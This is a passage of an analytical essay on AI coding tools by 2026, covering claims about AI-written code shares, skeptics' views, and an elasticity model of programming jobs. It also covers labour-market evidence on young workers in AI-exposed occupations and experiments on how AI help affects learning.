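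The reply therefore rebuts the use of older studies to claim that AI slows programmers down today, but it does not show that the newest systems have stopped creating technical debt. Testing that would require following projects for months after adoption, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did. The FrontierCode result gives some reason to expect that careless use would still do damage.

### How much code AI writes, and how much it does alone

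In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) pointed out that this could mean either that AI produced 80% of the lines OpenAI added to its software, or that it played some part, perhaps only suggesting a correction, in 80% of the coding work. Brockman's remark that it was "hard to know what percent is not" written by AI fits the second reading better. He also had an interest in a high number, since OpenAI was raising and spending vast sums on the promise of such gains from AI.

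In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed code instead of writing it line by line.

Neither percentage measures how much AI did without supervision. AI can write all of the code while a person chooses the task, rejects two attempts, explains what went wrong and approves the third. For example, months after Brockman gave his 80% figure, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of those two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

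In 2021, Metz had passed over Jeremy Howard's doubts about Copilot. Howard thought the newer claims missed the point as well. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, an interview from early 2026, he called language models "really bad at software engineering" and said this might always be true. He compared using them to playing a slot machine, because adjusting the prompt and settings gives the user an illusion of control.

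He said nobody was producing 50 times as much high-quality software as before, and a study he had helped conduct found only a "tiny uptick" in what people released. Anthropic's 45-fold increase does not refute this, because it measures the amount of code, and Howard had complained since 2021 that these tools write too much of it.

His explanation of why models fail is more doubtful. He argued that they combine what is in their training data extremely well but break down outside it, like a curve fitted to a set of points that veers off wildly after the last one. In his own research, he saw models go from very clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day. This is useful testimony from someone who works on unusual problems, but he gave it before the November 2026 results. Models that can complete day-long tasks are hard to describe as simply bad at software engineering.

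Howard's worry about code that no one understands is harder to answer. He asked whether he would bet his company's product on such code, and said he did not know. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code as before cannot read each line as closely. Automatic tests and other AI systems have to do some of the checking, and the engineer has to decide how far to trust them.

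## Programmers' jobs and training since 2021

Metz argued in 2021 that Codex did not threaten professional coders' jobs, but he did not ask whether companies would need fewer programmers once each could do more. The answer depends on how much more software people buy when it becomes cheaper. Brockman and Partovi had forecast that demand would keep growing. OpenAI was more cautious in its *Economic Impacts Research Agenda*, where it treated Codex's effects on individuals, firms and society as still needing study.

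### Does faster programming mean fewer programmers?

Economists use the price elasticity of demand, e, to measure how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1.5%.

Suppose programmers become twice as productive, their labour is the only cost of making software, and competition forces companies to pass on the whole saving. The price then falls by half. If e is the same at every price, customers buy 2^e times as much software. Each piece takes half as much labour, so employment is multiplied by 2^e / 2, or 2^(e−1). The last column of the table shows what happens if programmers' labour is only half the cost.

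| Elasticity (e) | Software sold | Programmers employed | Programmers employed if their labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.58 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 0.67 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 0.77 |

If the price of software falls in proportion to the labor needed to write it, the number of programming jobs falls when e, the price elasticity of demand for software, is below 1 and rises when e is above 1. The rise is the Jevons paradox, which Slashdot's readers had raised in 2021. But software companies also pay for servers, sales and customer support. If these make up half the cost and stay the same, doubling programmers' productivity cuts the price by only a quarter, and e has to be about 2.4 to keep employment level. The price also falls less if companies keep part of the saving as profit.

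There is some reason to think that demand for software is elastic. Ryan Salva, who once led the Copilot team at GitHub and later moved to Google, said in Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?* that every team he had worked on had a long backlog of ideas and lacked only the capacity to build them. He added that AI was also "inviting more people to participate in the creative process". That is less comforting for programmers, because a school principal who makes an app with Claude Code adds to the amount of software without adding a programming job. The formula assumes that every new piece of software needs some of a programmer's time, which becomes a less safe assumption as coding agents improve.

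Brockman talked about demand again in April 2026, calling the demand for intelligence "unlimited" in an interview at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026). But he was explaining why OpenAI wanted more computing power, and demand for what OpenAI sells can grow without creating programming jobs.

He also said that one of his systems engineers had written a design document for a complicated project, which the engineer expected to take his team a week. The engineer gave the document to a model before going to bed and found the work finished when he woke up. The anecdote comes from someone selling the product, and the team presumably had other work to do. Still, a week of a team's skilled work goes well beyond the "drudge work" that Brockman had told Metz AI was taking away.

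In *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, Munis (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as predicting that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of 2026. The headline's claim that software engineers "could go extinct this year" overstates his prediction. Cherny expected "builder" to replace the job title as everyone learned to code with AI, and he said he still checked the code Claude wrote for him.

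### How many programmers there are

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers separately from software developers. It projected that computer programmer jobs would fall by 6%, or 7,200, between 2024 and 2034, which implies a 2024 total of about 120,000. The bureau's August 2026 projections, as reported by the pay website Wagedex, show software developer jobs rising by 10.2%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035.

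Developers outnumber programmers by about 14 to 1, so a headline about the decline of "computer programmers" concerns a small occupation. The projected growth in developer jobs is more than twenty times the loss of programming jobs. But these are forecasts, and they don't measure what AI has done so far.

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) combined a monthly household survey with a database of what each occupation involves, which they used to identify occupations with a lot of programming. People in these occupations make up about 3.7% of all US workers, according to The Decoder. The number of coders was still growing, but the growth rate had nearly halved since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

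About a third of coders work in IT services, so a slump in that industry could have caused the slowdown. Crane and Soto adjusted for shocks to the industries that employ coders and found that these did not explain it. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they estimate the shortfall at about 3 percentage points of growth a year. After three years, that would leave employment roughly 8 or 9% lower than it would otherwise have been, a substantial loss even though total employment did not fall in any year.

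Payroll records are gloomier. ADP Research, part of a company that runs payrolls for many US employers, found that the country had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different occupations and years, but conclusions about programmers' jobs depend heavily on who counts as a coder.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

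The most detailed evidence on age comes from the same company's records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. The most exposed group includes software developers and computer programmers, but also accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives.

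Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

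Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their departure rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations. AI as Normal Technology offers a plausible reason. Firing people is expensive and loses the knowledge that makes AI useful, while a company that stops hiring can shrink to the same size within a few years through normal turnover.

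The other studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite mostly agree. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in California in jobs exposed to AI. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, using résumés and job advertisements, and Tucker, using government records, found that fewer people were entering entry-level roles.

This makes "threatens no job" an ambiguous claim, because a tool can leave every working programmer employed and still keep out people who were about to enter the profession. Most of the experts in Metz's 2026 article expected that the programmers AI replaced would be junior ones.

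Interviews with working programmers can mislead. *Coding After Coders* (Willison, 2026) discusses an article for which Clive Thompson of the *New York Times Magazine* spoke to more than 70 developers, many from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. They were generally optimistic, but people who already have such jobs are much safer than people still applying for them. Willison also noticed that an Apple engineer who disliked the change had asked to remain anonymous, and he suspected that company politics was silencing others.

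### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their results descriptive and did not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Several other changes affected young workers and technology companies at about the same time.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the fall in hiring in AI-exposed occupations to AI alone. Two papers found that it began between March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates, and the release of ChatGPT eight months later. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, pointed out that AI models could do very little in 2022. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work is another possible cause, because it makes it harder for new employees to learn on the job and so makes them less worth hiring.

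Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates left this gap almost unchanged, and adjusting for remote work reduced it only to 15 or 17 points, depending on the measure. The researchers acknowledged that their interest-rate measure came from before 2020 and mostly reflected industries that produce goods, so it may miss what higher rates did to office work.

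They also dropped all computer occupations from the data, and the result hardly changed. This is good evidence that the wider pattern is not just a slump in the technology industry. But because this test excludes programmers, it provides no evidence about them. Pandemic over-hiring could still explain much of what happened to them, and so could a 2022 tax change that stopped US companies from immediately deducting the cost of software development.

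Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made the biggest difference, shrinking the 18-point gap to 9. It is unclear which figure is better. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, the adjustment removes a difference that AI did not cause, but if language models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, it removes part of AI's real effect.

Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. The researchers calculate that the gap has moved about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their position in 2018 and 2019. A return to normal should have ended in late 2022, when exposed jobs were back at that position, but the decline continued for more than three years. This is the best reason to look for a lasting cause, though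 it does not show that the cause is AI.

In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from zero. In the payroll data, it was 13.2 points for the same period. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the payroll study is probably a better guide to their prospects than to those of young workers in general.

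Several research groups, including Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, have found no widespread loss of jobs in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same when they combined all ages. These results are compatible with a serious problem for young workers, who make up less than a tenth of those in the payroll data. A 19% shortfall among them lowers total employment by less than 2%, which is easy to miss.

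The evidence that programmers' employment has grown more slowly and that beginners have had a harder start is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much AI contributed. AI was probably not the main cause in 2022, when the tools could barely complete a function. It is a much more likely cause of the widening gap since mid-2025, when agents became good enough to do the tasks companies used to give new employees.

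### Learning to program with AI

In August 2021 Brockman told Axios that Codex could "remove barriers of entry" to coding, and Tom Smith compared it to a personal tutor. A tool can help beginners produce a program without teaching them anything, so experiments on learning have to test people after they stop using the AI.

In 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with professional software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that engineers who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. The difference in quiz scores was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it.

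Screen recordings suggested a possible explanation, as engineers who stayed engaged with the problem while using AI tended to keep what they learned, while those who delegated the work to it did not. But the participants chose how to use the tool, and those who delegated may have been less interested in the library from the start. The recordings therefore do not prove that changing a person's habits would change the result.

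Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect the same year. In their supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage as soon as they had to work alone. The task apparently involved writing rather than programming, so the study is less direct evidence about Codex.

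In a larger set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI also improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Jeremy Howard had likewise learned more from a web search than from Copilot's ready-made answer.

AI can tutor people who use it that way, but coding tools do not encourage this, because their main purpose is to supply the solution. An agent that plans, writes and tests a whole program leaves the learner even less to do. Shen and Tamkin's participants were professionals who knew what understanding a library involves. Complete beginners might learn more from good explanations because they have more to learn, or they might not notice gaps in their understanding.

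People also learn programming at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster employment growth for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring rather than from textbooks. Programmers have usually acquired it in junior jobs. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced people later, but if most companies do this, fewer experienced people will be available. It is too early to test this with employment data.

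Courses are unlikely to replace that experience. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that programmers typically need a bachelor's degree. According to Vice, Partovi told *Wired* in 2021 that easier coding would let computer science education focus on "higher-level computational thinking concepts". But these concepts are still the kind of formal knowledge that universities teach, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in the occupations that relied most on such knowledge.
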